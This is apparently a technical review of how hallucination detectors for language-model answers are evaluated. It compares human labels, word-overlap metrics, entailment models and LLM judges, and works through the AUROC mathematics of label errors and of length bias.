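GPT-5.4 marked about three quarters of the correct answers as hallucinated with the faithfulness prompt, but only 15% with the correctness prompt. The change was largest on Mistral's answers, which tended to be long, and GPT-5.4's kappa on them rose from 0.021 to 0.619. With the faithfulness prompt, it had labeled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinated, including 144 of the 147 correct ones. A researcher who scored a detector on those labels would have only three answers labeled as not hallucinated to compare with the other 297.

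Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the prompt. Its kappa on the same answers was 0.693 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.706 with the correctness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues don't establish why the two models differ. GPT-5.4 may have applied the faithfulness prompt literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted harmless additions despite its instructions. If so, GPT-5.4 followed its instructions more closely, and it disagreed with the human annotators because they weren't labeling faithfulness. Nobody labeled these answers by hand for faithfulness, so the study can't show which model judged it better.

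Every judge also missed more hallucinations with the correctness prompt. Over all 900 answers, the drop in false alarms (correct answers marked as hallucinated) more than made up for this with every judge, though only narrowly with Claude Opus 4.7, which had raised few to begin with. Llama-3-8B still did badly. With the correctness prompt, it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations, including 117 of Mistral's 153, and its kappa fell on two of the three sets of answers. All seven judges had passed a test with six simple cases, one of them a correct answer with a true addition, so Llama-3-8B could evidently follow the rule on easy examples but not apply it reliably to real ones.

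A longer version of the correctness prompt includes an instruction to label any confident, specific answer as a hallucination when the reference answer is a refusal, such as "I have no comment". The longer prompt didn't significantly improve GPT-5-mini's labels for any of the three models.

### Separating the criterion from the wording

The correctness prompt is longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so the better agreement could come from clearer instructions rather than the change of criterion. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini labeled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

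| Criterion | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, structured prompt | Correct answers marked, short prompt | Correct answers marked, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 | 53% | 64% |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 | 12% | 11% |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with short prompts and by 0.434 with structured ones. Adding structure made little difference to agreement under factual correctness and reduced it under faithfulness, which would happen if the structured prompt led the judge to apply an unsuitable criterion more strictly. Switching the criterion changed about 30% of the labels with short prompts, whereas adding structure to the correctness prompt changed 4%.

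Changing the criterion also changes whether the judge may use outside knowledge. Both faithfulness prompts forbid it, while the correctness prompts depend on it, because a judge can't otherwise tell whether an addition is true. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of changing the criterion and allowing outside knowledge, which are hard to separate in practice.

Valjakka and colleagues also tested the effect of additions by removing them from the answers. With the faithfulness prompt, the share of correct answers marked as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The sample size, inferred from the reported figures, was 138 correct answers. Removing the additions corrected the labels of 45 of these answers and made four correct labels wrong. Additions therefore caused more than half of the false alarms in this sample. Either the 32 false alarms left after the removal had other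 causes, or the shortened answers still contained something that the reference didn't support.

### Word overlap and entailment on the same answers

The same 900 answers show how the other automatic labelers compare. The entailment model was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that took the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. The strict rule marked an answer as hallucinated if its entailment probability was below 0.5. For the other rows, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best agreement with the human labels for each model's answers.

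| Labeler | Kappa across the three models | Correct answers marked, of 499 | Hallucinations missed, of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | 0.025 to 0.053 | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment, best threshold | 0.217 to 0.395 | 187 | 120 |
| BERTScore, best threshold | 0.387 to 0.486 | 128 | 127 |
| ROUGE-L, best threshold | 0.403 to 0.483 | 48 | 197 |

Strict entailment rejected 94% of the correct answers, and over 98% of its errors for each model were false alarms. The best threshold was 0.01, the lowest above zero that the researchers tried, which rejects an answer only if its entailment probability is below 1%. Agreement was still modest at that threshold, so a badly chosen threshold wasn't the only problem.

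ROUGE-L mostly made the opposite error, accepting wrong answers, because the best thresholds here were low, between 0.03 and 0.07. At 0.03, a correct answer of up to 65 words can pass against a one-word reference, but a wrong answer can also pass with very little overlap. If the reference is a phrase or a sentence, a shared "the" can be enough. At the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 common in detector papers, ROUGE-L instead tends to reject correct answers for being too long.

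The researchers chose these thresholds using the same labels they used for scoring, which inflates the labelers' scores. When they instead chose each threshold on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest, ROUGE-L's kappa was between 0.353 and 0.473.

### Why AlignScore did well and strict entailment did badly

AlignScore, which also checks whether one text supports another, was one of the two labelers that agreed most closely with people in the study by Santilli and colleagues. This seems to contradict the result for strict entailment, but the results differ partly because the two groups of annotators were answering different questions.

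Santilli and colleagues asked their annotators whether the proposed answer was equivalent to the reference in the context of the question. The guidelines told them not to use their own knowledge or do research, and to accept extra detail as long as it didn't introduce a contradiction. This is a third standard, and any two of the three would label at least one of the answers below differently.

| Answer, with "Paris" as the reference | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | Equivalence |
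|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "I am not sure." | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An annotator who ignores outside knowledge has no reason to reject the founding date, so a labeler can agree with that annotator without knowing anything about Paris. If the annotator judged factual correctness instead, the labeler would need to know that the date is false. Having annotators ignore outside knowledge therefore made the task easier for AlignScore. The prompted judge had a similar advantage, because the question in its prompt, taken from Farquhar and colleagues, is almost the same as the one in the guidelines.

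But the difference in standards doesn't explain why strict entailment raised so many false alarms. The equivalence guidelines also accept the remark about the Seine, so a labeler that rejected every unsupported addition would have agreed poorly with those annotators too. At least three other differences could have helped AlignScore:

- **Answer length.** Santilli and colleagues told their models to reply in a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for additions. The answers in the other study could run to 96 or 128 tokens, and 29% of them were cut off at the limit.
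- **The model.** AlignScore's training covered more kinds of task, and it may have learned to give a high score when the main answer matches. The T5 model's training data consisted mainly of entailment, fact-checking and paraphrase pairs, and Valjakka and colleagues don't claim that it represents entailment models in general.
- **The input.** The T5 model received the reference without the question, so even a correct answer with no additions could fail, as in the Titanic example. Santilli and colleagues don't specify which text AlignScore treated as the source. If it was the answer, additions would have done no harm, because a longer answer can still entail the reference.

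Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. AlignScore's result is good evidence that it can recognize short answers equivalent to a reference, but it isn't evidence that AlignScore can find false details in longer answers.

### How reliable the human labels are

Human labels contain errors too, and the agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how many. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, or 9.7%. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was wrong about 5% of the time. A perfect labeler would then agree with the first annotator on only about 95% of the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 with the correctness prompt agreed with the first annotator on 88%, and the second annotator did so on 90%.

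The true error rate could be higher, because annotators can make the same mistake. Both annotators followed the same protocol and could consult the same websites. The protocol also let them use AI tools to check facts, though not as the only basis for a label. If a tool misled an annotator into making the same mistake as a judge, the judge's error would count as correct. The researchers didn't record how often the annotators used outside sources, so the effect can't be estimated.

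Longer answers were harder to label, especially for the judges. On complete answers, the three best judges had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the first annotator, almost as high as the second annotator's 0.83. On answers cut off by the length limit, the judges' kappas fell to 0.53–0.58, while the second annotator's fell only to 0.75. Length matters more than the cut-off itself, since the same judges disagreed with the first annotator on 4–5% of answers with up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers with 96 or more. A long answer contains more details to check, and the judges had to rely on memory, while the annotators could search.

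This pattern also limits how far the study's results apply to other models. All three answering models were small, the questions were in English, and most of the labels came from one person, with no discussion to settle disagreements. A judge that does well on a small model's short answers may do worse on a more capable model's longer answers.

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that they were measuring the right thing. Four people who follow the equivalence guidelines should all accept "Paris, founded in 1887". Their kappa could be 1, and their labels would still be wrong for testing a detector of false statements. A researcher therefore needs to know what instructions the annotators received before checking a judge against their labels.

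### Choosing the criterion

Reference faithfulness is the right criterion for answers that should stay within a source. Factual correctness is right for open questions when the purpose is to catch false statements, but the labeler must know the facts or be able to look them up. Equivalence works for measuring whether a model answered the question, if errors in additional details don't matter.

The choice also affects detector results. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in all ten samples but gives a different founding date in each. The samples don't imply one another, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups and gives a high score. If the date in the labeled answer is false, the label under factual correctness is 1, and the high score counts in the detector's favor. The same score counts against the detector under equivalence, where the label is 0.

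If the model instead adds a different true remark each time, semantic entropy is high again, although nothing in the answers is false. The answer is labeled 0 for factual correctness, so the detector has raised a false alarm. But it is labeled 1 for reference faithfulness because the reference doesn't mention the remark, so under that label the false alarm counts as a correct detection.

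## Label errors that follow the detector's score

Every labeler mislabels some answers, whichever criterion it applies. All detectors in a comparison are tested against the same wrong labels, and the comparison can still be trusted if the errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores. But if the labeler tends to err on answers that one detector scores unusually high or low, the errors help some detectors and hurt others. Santilli et al. and Ielanskyi et al. independently worked out the mathematics of both cases.

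### Errors that only add noise

AUROC compares pairs of answers, one labeled hallucinated and one labeled correct. Let A be the detector's true AUROC. Let a be the share of truly hallucinated answers among those labeled correct, and b the share of truly correct answers among those labeled hallucinated. Suppose that among answers of the same true status, the score gives no hint of which ones have wrong labels. A random pair then belongs to one of four kinds:

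| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| One of each, both labels right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| One of each, both labels wrong | ab | 1 − A |
| Two hallucinated answers | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Two correct answers | b(1 − a) | ½ |

When both labels are wrong, the detector agrees with them only if it ranks the pair the wrong way round. When both answers have the same true status, the detector can only agree with the labels by luck. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

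measured AUROC = A(1 − a − b) + (a + b)/2.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 measures 0.68, and one with 0.70 measures 0.62. Both figures are too low, but the better detector still comes out ahead. The reason is easier to see if the formula is written in terms of the lead over chance:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

The labeler's errors multiply every detector's margin above 0.5 by the same factor, here 0.6. The detectors' ranking stays the same as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information and every detector scores 0.5. If it is above 1, the ranking reverses.

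A labeler that makes many errors can still pass this test. *The Illusion of Progress* checked ROUGE-L against human labels and found that 3 of the 33 answers it accepted were hallucinated and 100 of the 167 it rejected were correct. That makes a = 0.09 and b = 0.60, so the factor is 0.31, compared with 0.71 for the language-model judge. If ROUGE-L's errors were random, it would still rank the detectors correctly on average, but a true gap of 0.10 between two detectors would shrink to 0.03. A smaller gap takes more answers to detect. Even at a factor of 0.6, it takes nearly three times as many as with error-free labels.

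The main text of the paper by Santilli and colleagues calls the measured AUROC "unbiased" when errors are random, but the appendix correctly says it is biased towards 0.5. Only the expected ranking is unaffected. The appendix also calls a and b the false positive and false negative rates, although those names normally refer to shares of the truly negative and truly positive answers. The share of correct answers that ROUGE-L rejected in the human check is 0.77, not 0.60, and putting 0.77 into the formula would give the wrong result.

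### Flipping labels at random

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a shorter formula for a simpler kind of noise, in which each label flips with the same probability p:

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p.

This is the same result with a = b = p, but a and b both equal p only if there are as many hallucinated answers as correct ones. If there are 90 hallucinated answers and 10 correct ones, and a tenth of the labels in each group are flipped, nine of the 18 answers labeled correct are hallucinated, so a = 0.5. Only one of the 82 answers labeled hallucinated is correct, so b is about 0.01. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.65, whereas the shorter formula gives 0.74. Unequal groups are common in practice, as both models' low accuracy on SQuAD shows.

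Random errors also cancel out only over many answers. In a single dataset, they can happen to fall on answers that one detector ranks well and another ranks badly, which distorts the comparison as a systematic error would. Ielanskyi and colleagues make this point about judges, whose labels change with the model, the prompt and the random sampling of the reply. When they scored the same detector on the same answers with different judges, the standard deviation of its AUROC reached 0.04, about the size of many published gaps between detectors.

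### Errors that favor a detector

A small invented example shows how much worse things get when the errors follow the score. There are 100 answers, and the labeler is right about all of them except the long correct ones, which it marks as hallucinated:

| True status | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25, labeled correct | 25, labeled hallucinated |
| Hallucinated | 25, labeled hallucinated | 25, labeled hallucinated |

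Suppose a detector gives every long answer a score of 1 and every short answer a score of 0. Half of the hallucinated answers and half of the correct ones are long, so its true AUROC is 0.50. However, 75 answers are labeled hallucinated, 50 of which are long, and 25 are labeled correct, all of which are short. If each answer labeled hallucinated is paired with each answer labeled correct, the detector scores the first higher in two thirds of the pairs and ties in the rest, which gives an AUROC of 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.83.

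A detector whose score does not depend on answer length, and whose true AUROC is 0.70, would have a measured AUROC of 0.63, because the label errors are random for this detector, with a = 0 and b = 1/3. A researcher using these labels would therefore choose the useless length-based detector over the useful one. An equally useless detector that gave short answers the higher score would have a measured AUROC of 0.17.

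Labeler errors are shared errors if they correlate with the detector's score among answers that are all truly correct or all truly hallucinated. Santilli and colleagues call this "mutual bias". Shared errors raise the measured AUROC when the labeler wrongly rejects correct answers with high detector scores or wrongly accepts hallucinated answers with low ones. The opposite pattern lowers it.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also have a formula for errors that depend on the answer, which allows a detector to rank mislabeled answers better or worse than the others. But when both answers in a pair have the same true status and only one is mislabeled, the formula still assumes a 50% chance that the detector ranks them in the order the labels imply. In the example, each such pair contains one long and one short correct answer, and the length detector always ranks them in that order. The formula would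 put this detector's measured AUROC at no more than 0.67, so it can understate the problem.

Santilli and colleagues claim that any mutual bias distorts the ranking, which is slightly too strong because shared errors can cancel. If the labeler in the example had rejected 10 long correct answers and accepted 10 long hallucinated ones, the length detector would have scored 0.50, its true value. The errors in word-overlap labels are unlikely to cancel, because these labels reject long correct answers and accept some short wrong ones. Both errors raise the score of a detector that rates long answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

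Label errors can also inflate the score of a detector that has some real skill. Suppose that 60% of the hallucinated answers and 40% of the correct ones are long, so that length has a true AUROC of 0.60. If the labeler again rejects every long correct answer, the measured AUROC rises to 0.86, and most of the detector's apparent advantage over chance comes from the label errors.

A detector normally doesn't see the labels and the labeler doesn't see the score, so an error they share has to come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could be one such cause, since a model gives them low probabilities and the reference answer is less likely to contain them. They studied length because it seemed the most serious cause.

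### Length in the labels and in the scores

Their experiment changed only the labeler. They ran eight detectors on answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral), using TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD with its passages, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They scored the detectors against seven kinds of labeler, some at several thresholds. As a check, they included two baselines that count an answer's tokens or characters.

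To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues used the 450 answers that all four human annotators had labeled. The table gives each labeler's kappa with those annotators and its rank correlation with answer length in tokens, both from the final version of their paper. A negative correlation means that the labeler tends to mark longer answers wrong. SentenceBERT compares texts using one embedding for each whole text.

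| Labeler | Kappa with annotators | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.4 | 0.47 to 0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
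| Language-model judge | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |

The annotators agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86, so AlignScore and the judge agreed with them about as well as a fifth annotator would. The labelers that correlate strongly with length are the ones that agreed poorly with the annotators. BERTScore depends on length as strongly as ROUGE-L does.

Many detectors' scores also depend on answer length. When a high score means hallucinated, the correlation with length is 0.9 for the score based on the answer's probability, 0.4 for an entropy that ignores meaning, 0.3 for length-normalized semantic entropy and −0.1 for semantic entropy without length normalization. It is −0.3 for perplexity, so longer answers tend to get slightly lower hallucination scores. These signs are reversed from the paper's plot, which appears to show scores as confidence, because the probability-based score falls with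 length there but should rise if it measures uncertainty.

Mathematically, overlap labels should overstate how well the answer-probability score performs and understate how well perplexity does. The rankings did change most for detectors such as these. The two length baselines were competitive with real detectors under the overlap and embedding labels but came last under AlignScore and the judge. Santilli and colleagues think the same effect may explain why LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark, ranked the answer-probability score so high. The three labelers that agreed best with people also produced similar detector rankings, as one would expect if their remaining errors were few and mostly random.

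The human labels support this conclusion only indirectly, because the researchers used them to evaluate the labelers and did not report any detector's AUROC against them. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, so the agreement figures may not hold for the other three.

### The same detectors under two labelers

*The Illusion of Progress* reports each detector's AUROC under ROUGE-L and under a judge, for the same answers. In its best-known result, perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open has an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L and 0.584 under the judge. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting value, as the paper does in its averaged comparison of prompts, gives a drop of 31.5%. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, the lead over chance may be more informative. It falls from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of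 about three quarters.

These tables can also be used to test whether the errors were random. If both labelers made only random errors, each would shrink every detector's lead by its own fixed factor, so the ratio of the lead under ROUGE-L to the lead under the judge would be the same for every detector. The next table gives this ratio for Llama on TriviaQA with example answers in the prompt and for Mistral on NQ-Open without them. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states differ between samples. Mean length is the average length of the sampled answers.

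| Detector | Llama: ROUGE-L | Llama: judge | Ratio of leads | Mistral: ROUGE-L | Mistral: judge | Ratio of leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.92 | 0.852 | 0.584 | 4.2 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.91 | 0.718 | 0.645 | 1.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.800 | 0.849 | 0.86 | 0.836 | 0.729 | 1.5 |
| EigenScore | 0.745 | 0.762 | 0.94 | 0.873 | 0.669 | 2.2 |
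| Effective rank | 0.620 | 0.638 | 0.87 | 0.925 | 0.678 | 2.4 |
| Answer length | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0.86 | 0.934 | 0.634 | 3.2 |
| Mean length | 0.681 | 0.716 | 0.84 | 0.890 | 0.643 | 2.7 |

For Llama, the ratios are nearly constant. Every lead is roughly a tenth smaller with ROUGE-L than with the judge, and the order of the detectors hardly changes. So the harmless case does occur, at least approximately, when the model gives short answers and the labeler makes few errors.

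For Mistral, the ratios run from 1.5 to 4.2, which random errors can't explain. They are also all above 1, although random errors would have made the leads smaller under the worse labeler. The error counts from the human check would put the ratio at about 0.44. (That sample wasn't random, so the exact figure means little.)

The detectors' ranking for Mistral also changes. Among the nine detectors the paper tests in this setting, including the length baselines, answer length ranks first under ROUGE-L and sixth under the judge, while semantic entropy moves from sixth to first. Across detectors and datasets for Mistral, the AUROCs under ROUGE-L and under the judge have a correlation of only 0.55.

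The researchers had adapted effective rank as a new detector, and it looked excellent against ROUGE labels, with an AUROC of 0.925. Against the judge's labels it reached only 0.678, and they now present it as a negative result that shows how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors. A dependence on answer length is unsurprising, because a set of internal states can't spread out in more dimensions than it has members. If the calculation uses one state for each token of the answer, a two-token answer can't have an effective rank above 2.

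### Detectors that may be the wrong way round

Another problem with the paper's figures affects its best-known result. Its full tables give 216 AUROC values for individual datasets, and none is below 0.5, the chance level, although twelve are within 0.02 of it. Without adjustment, some of the detectors near chance should have scored slightly below 0.5. The researchers probably reversed a detector's direction whenever its AUROC was below 0.5, although the paper doesn't mention this.

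Two of the results are hard to explain otherwise. According to the paper, a low effective rank may indicate a hallucination. But effective rank rises with the length of Mistral's answers (a correlation of 0.803), and ROUGE-L labels long answers as hallucinated, so the AUROC of 0.925 almost certainly comes from treating a high effective rank as the warning sign. Perplexity falls with the length of Mistral's answers (−0.423), so a detector that flags high perplexity should do badly under ROUGE-L. The AUROC of 0.852 probably comes from flagging answers with unusually low perplexity instead.

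If so, the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 still shows that the labels matter, but not that ROUGE-L makes ordinary perplexity look good for Mistral. ROUGE-L may have made it look bad. Someone using the detector without labels also couldn't know which direction to choose. The comparison of ratios is still valid because it depends only on the distance from 0.5.

### Repeating the answer

In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in each of Mistral's answers to make them longer without changing their content. They then measured AUROC again.

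| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repetition raises the detector's AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, even though it doesn't make true answers false and so shouldn't help the detector find false ones.

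ROUGE-L's length limit may explain this. At a threshold of 0.3, an answer can pass only if it is no more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. Repeating an answer four times makes it five times as long, so it can pass only if the original had at most 1.13 times as many words as the reference. Almost all the answers that still pass consist of the reference alone. If the researchers recomputed the labels after each repetition, as their conclusion about ROUGE implies, the labels came to depend mainly on the original answer's length. A detector that responds to length can predict such labels very well.

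The paper doesn't name the detector used in this experiment. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity, but the one for SQuAD does not (0.842 here, 0.516 in the full tables). The experiment also has no version with judge labels, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the labels and how much from changes in the detector's scores, which repeated text also affects.

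### Whether length carries real information

One could defend the affected detectors by arguing that length is a legitimate clue to errors. A model that knows the answer may state it in two words, while one that doesn't may pad its reply. Ielanskyi and colleagues included answer length among their detectors for this reason and compared the padding to what people do in public debates. *The Illusion of Progress* adds that a model may elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error can lead to others. If so, a detector that responds to length is partly responding to a real sign of error.

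The judge's labels give this reply some support. The table shows average AUROCs over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

| Detector, under the judge's labels | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| Mean length | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths | 0.675 | 0.751 | 0.530 | 0.610 |
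| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |

Answer length stays well above chance in every column. With examples in the prompt, the AUROC of mean length for Mistral is within 0.02 of that of semantic entropy, a far more complex method. The examples lower the AUROC of answer length under ROUGE-L, from 0.790 to 0.692 for Llama and from 0.908 to 0.865 for Mistral, but raise it under the judge. Because the example answers are short, the model writes fewer long correct answers that ROUGE-L would wrongly reject, so the error shared by the labels and the length score shrinks. The examples may also make a long answer a stronger sign of hallucination, because the model has departed from the format it was shown.

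Refusals are another possible explanation, since the paper counts them as hallucinations and they tend to be full sentences. They could matter for Llama, which refused hundreds of questions, but they can't explain Mistral's results on TriviaQA. Mistral refused only 2 of 3,842 questions without examples and 11 with them, yet answer length still had AUROCs of 0.673 and 0.729.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found something similar with other models. When they averaged over several judges, answer length was among the three best of 14 detectors in 31% of their question-answering comparisons, compared with 21% expected by chance. They also conclude that correcting scores for length does harm in almost every setting, which would make sense if length were informative. But their question-answering results don't fit that conclusion well, because semantic entropy was among the three best in 56% of comparisons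 with length normalization and in only 12.5% without it.

All of this evidence relies on judges, which may have their own length bias. In the human check, GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 24 of 130 correct answers. If those were the longest 24, a detector based on length would score about 0.70 against the judge's labels even if length carried no information about correctness. This is a worst case, and the sample was chosen partly for its difficulty. But Valjakka and colleagues found that judges disagree with people more often on long answers, so some of length's apparent ability to predict hallucinations may come from the judge's errors.

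Even if length is a real clue to hallucination, it can't justify correlations as high as those in *The Illusion of Progress*. EigenScore's correlation with length is 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, and effective rank's is 0.763 and 0.803. Semantic entropy's is lower, at 0.436 and 0.631. If answer length has an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.70, a perfect detector, which gives 1 to every answer that the judge rejects and 0 to the rest, would have a correlation with length of only about 0.3 (assuming roughly normal lengths and equal groups). EigenScore and effective rank are therefore much more strongly correlated with length than hallucinations are.

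### Why the two studies disagree about length

Under judge labels, length came last in the experiment by Santilli and colleagues but beat several detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*. In the Santilli experiment, the correlation between length and the judge's labels rounded to 0.0, which corresponds to an AUROC within about 0.03 of chance. The two studies therefore disagree about whether length carries any information, not just about how good the other detectors are. The ranking alone would not show this, since the last of ten detectors could still have an AUROC of 0.65.

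The most likely reason is the prompt. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence. A model that follows this instruction writes one sentence whether or not it knows the answer, and the sentence's length depends largely on the question. *The Illusion of Progress* told models to answer "as briefly as possible", which allows anything from one word to a paragraph, so a model's uncertainty can affect the length of its answer more.

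The judges also differed. Santilli and colleagues' judge checked only for equivalence with the reference, so it would often have marked a long answer correct despite a wrong detail. GPT-4o mini may have been stricter about details. The datasets overlap only partly, since only one study used SimpleQA, and both used SQuAD but only one included its passages.

Both studies use Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and NQ-Open. Running that model on that dataset with both prompts, and labeling all the answers with the same judge, would show how much the prompt matters. Checking the judges for bias would be even easier, because both groups already have human labels. Neither group reports how well length alone predicts those labels.

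## Detectors and labelers that share a model, a source or a statistic

Answer length can distort a comparison even when the detector and the labeler share no component. In some studies they also share a component, such as an entailment model, a language model, a body of evidence or a calculation. One mistake can then affect both the detector's score and the label.

### The same entailment model

A researcher can use the same entailment model to group samples for semantic entropy and to label the answer by checking whether it matches the reference. Suppose the samples are "NYC", "The Big Apple" and "New York", and the reference is "New York City". If the model doesn't classify these names as equivalent, it puts the samples in separate groups, which makes the entropy high. It also fails to match the answer to the reference, so the answer is labeled 1, for hallucination. The answer is right,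 but the evaluation counts the detector's false alarm as a correct detection.

The opposite failure also helps the detector. If the entailment model treats "Ennio Moretti" and "Ennio Morricone" as equivalent, it can put different guesses in one group with a low score, and the wrong name gets the label 0.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 100 answers, 50 are correct and 50 are hallucinated, and the detector's score does not help tell them apart. The entailment model fails on 20% of each group. Each failure gives the answer the highest possible score and the label 1, and the labeler labels all the other answers correctly.

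| True status | Entailment model fails | Entailment model works |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10, top score, labeled 1 | 40, labeled 0 |
| Hallucinated | 10, top score, labeled 1 | 40, labeled 1 |

Twenty of the 60 answers labeled 1 have the top score, and none of the 40 labeled 0 do. The detector therefore ranks a third of the pairs correctly because of the failures and half of the rest correctly by chance, so its measured AUROC is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67. Its true AUROC is 0.50, because the top score is equally common among correct and hallucinated answers.

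Only ten of the 100 labels are wrong. For a detector that doesn't use the entailment model, these errors would be random and would lower a true AUROC of 0.70 to a measured 0.67, the same as the useless detector's.

This case is extreme because every labeling error coincides with a top score. In practice, the entailment model compares different texts as a labeler than as a detector. A name with many variants can make both comparisons fail, but an oddly worded reference affects only the label.

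No published study seems to have measured how often the two failures coincide. The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence of the detector's failure. It ran semantic entropy with DeBERTa, a common entailment model, and reports that missed entailments split groups of answers with the same meaning and inflate the entropy, especially for TriviaQA's short answers.

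*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) has a related overlap. It labels answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and computes semantic entropy in two ways, grouping samples with either DeBERTa or a Llama model. If the Llama version predicted the labels better, it might be grouping samples more accurately or making the same mistakes as the labeling model. Human labels for the same answers would help distinguish these explanations.

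### The same language model

An experiment can use the same language model to write the answers, supply the detector's score and judge the answers. The main danger is misconceptions that the model repeats, because detectors based on agreement or confidence tend to miss them. When the same model judges these false answers, it may accept them and label the detector's hardest cases as correct.

Suppose that 50 answers are correct, 25 are misconceptions and 25 are guesses. The model repeats the correct answers and the misconceptions in every sample, while the guesses change each time. A detector that gives guesses a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0 has a true AUROC of 0.75. If the judge accepts ten of the misconceptions as correct, the measured AUROC rises to 0.81. If it instead accepts five misconceptions and five guesses, the same number of errors lowers the measured AUROC to 0.71.

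When the same model writes and judges an answer, giving it a reference answer makes it less likely to accept its own errors. A judge that can see the reference "Canberra" is unlikely to accept "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. But the reference doesn't help with details it doesn't cover. If the model adds a false founding date that it learned in training, it is unlikely to catch the error as a judge.

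Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, come closest to observing a detector benefit from sharing a model with the labeler. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 100 TriviaQA questions and computed seven detector scores for each answer, including its length-normalized probability. The same Llama model, GPT-5.4-mini and several similarity rules then judged the answers, and a person labeled all of them. The wrong answers that the Llama judge accepted tended to have a high length-normalized probability under the same model. Such errors make a detector based on that probability look better. Ilia and Aziz infer this pattern from a plot of the scores and don't report how much the detector gained. The pattern also rests on few errors, because there were only 100 answers and the judge was fairly accurate.

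Such a pattern shows up only in a comparison with human labels, which most papers don't make. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text from a large archive of language-processing research. Sixty-one used an automatic labeler, and only 14 of those checked it against human judgments.

Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own text, gives similar evidence. A judge might favor its own answers because they are better, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known right answers. Judges still sometimes favored their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they answered poorly. Stronger models made fewer errors, but were more likely to favor their own answer when it was wrong. The bias shrank when judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict. These judges chose between responses, which leaves more room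 for preference than comparing one answer with a reference does.

### Errors that different models share

Using a judge from another company prevents a model from judging its own answers, but different models often make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues use such a judge in their benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini labels answers from Llama and Qwen models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair, they took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

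| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average over pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong option if both picked at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by sharing a company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by sharing a base architecture | 7.6 points | not tested |

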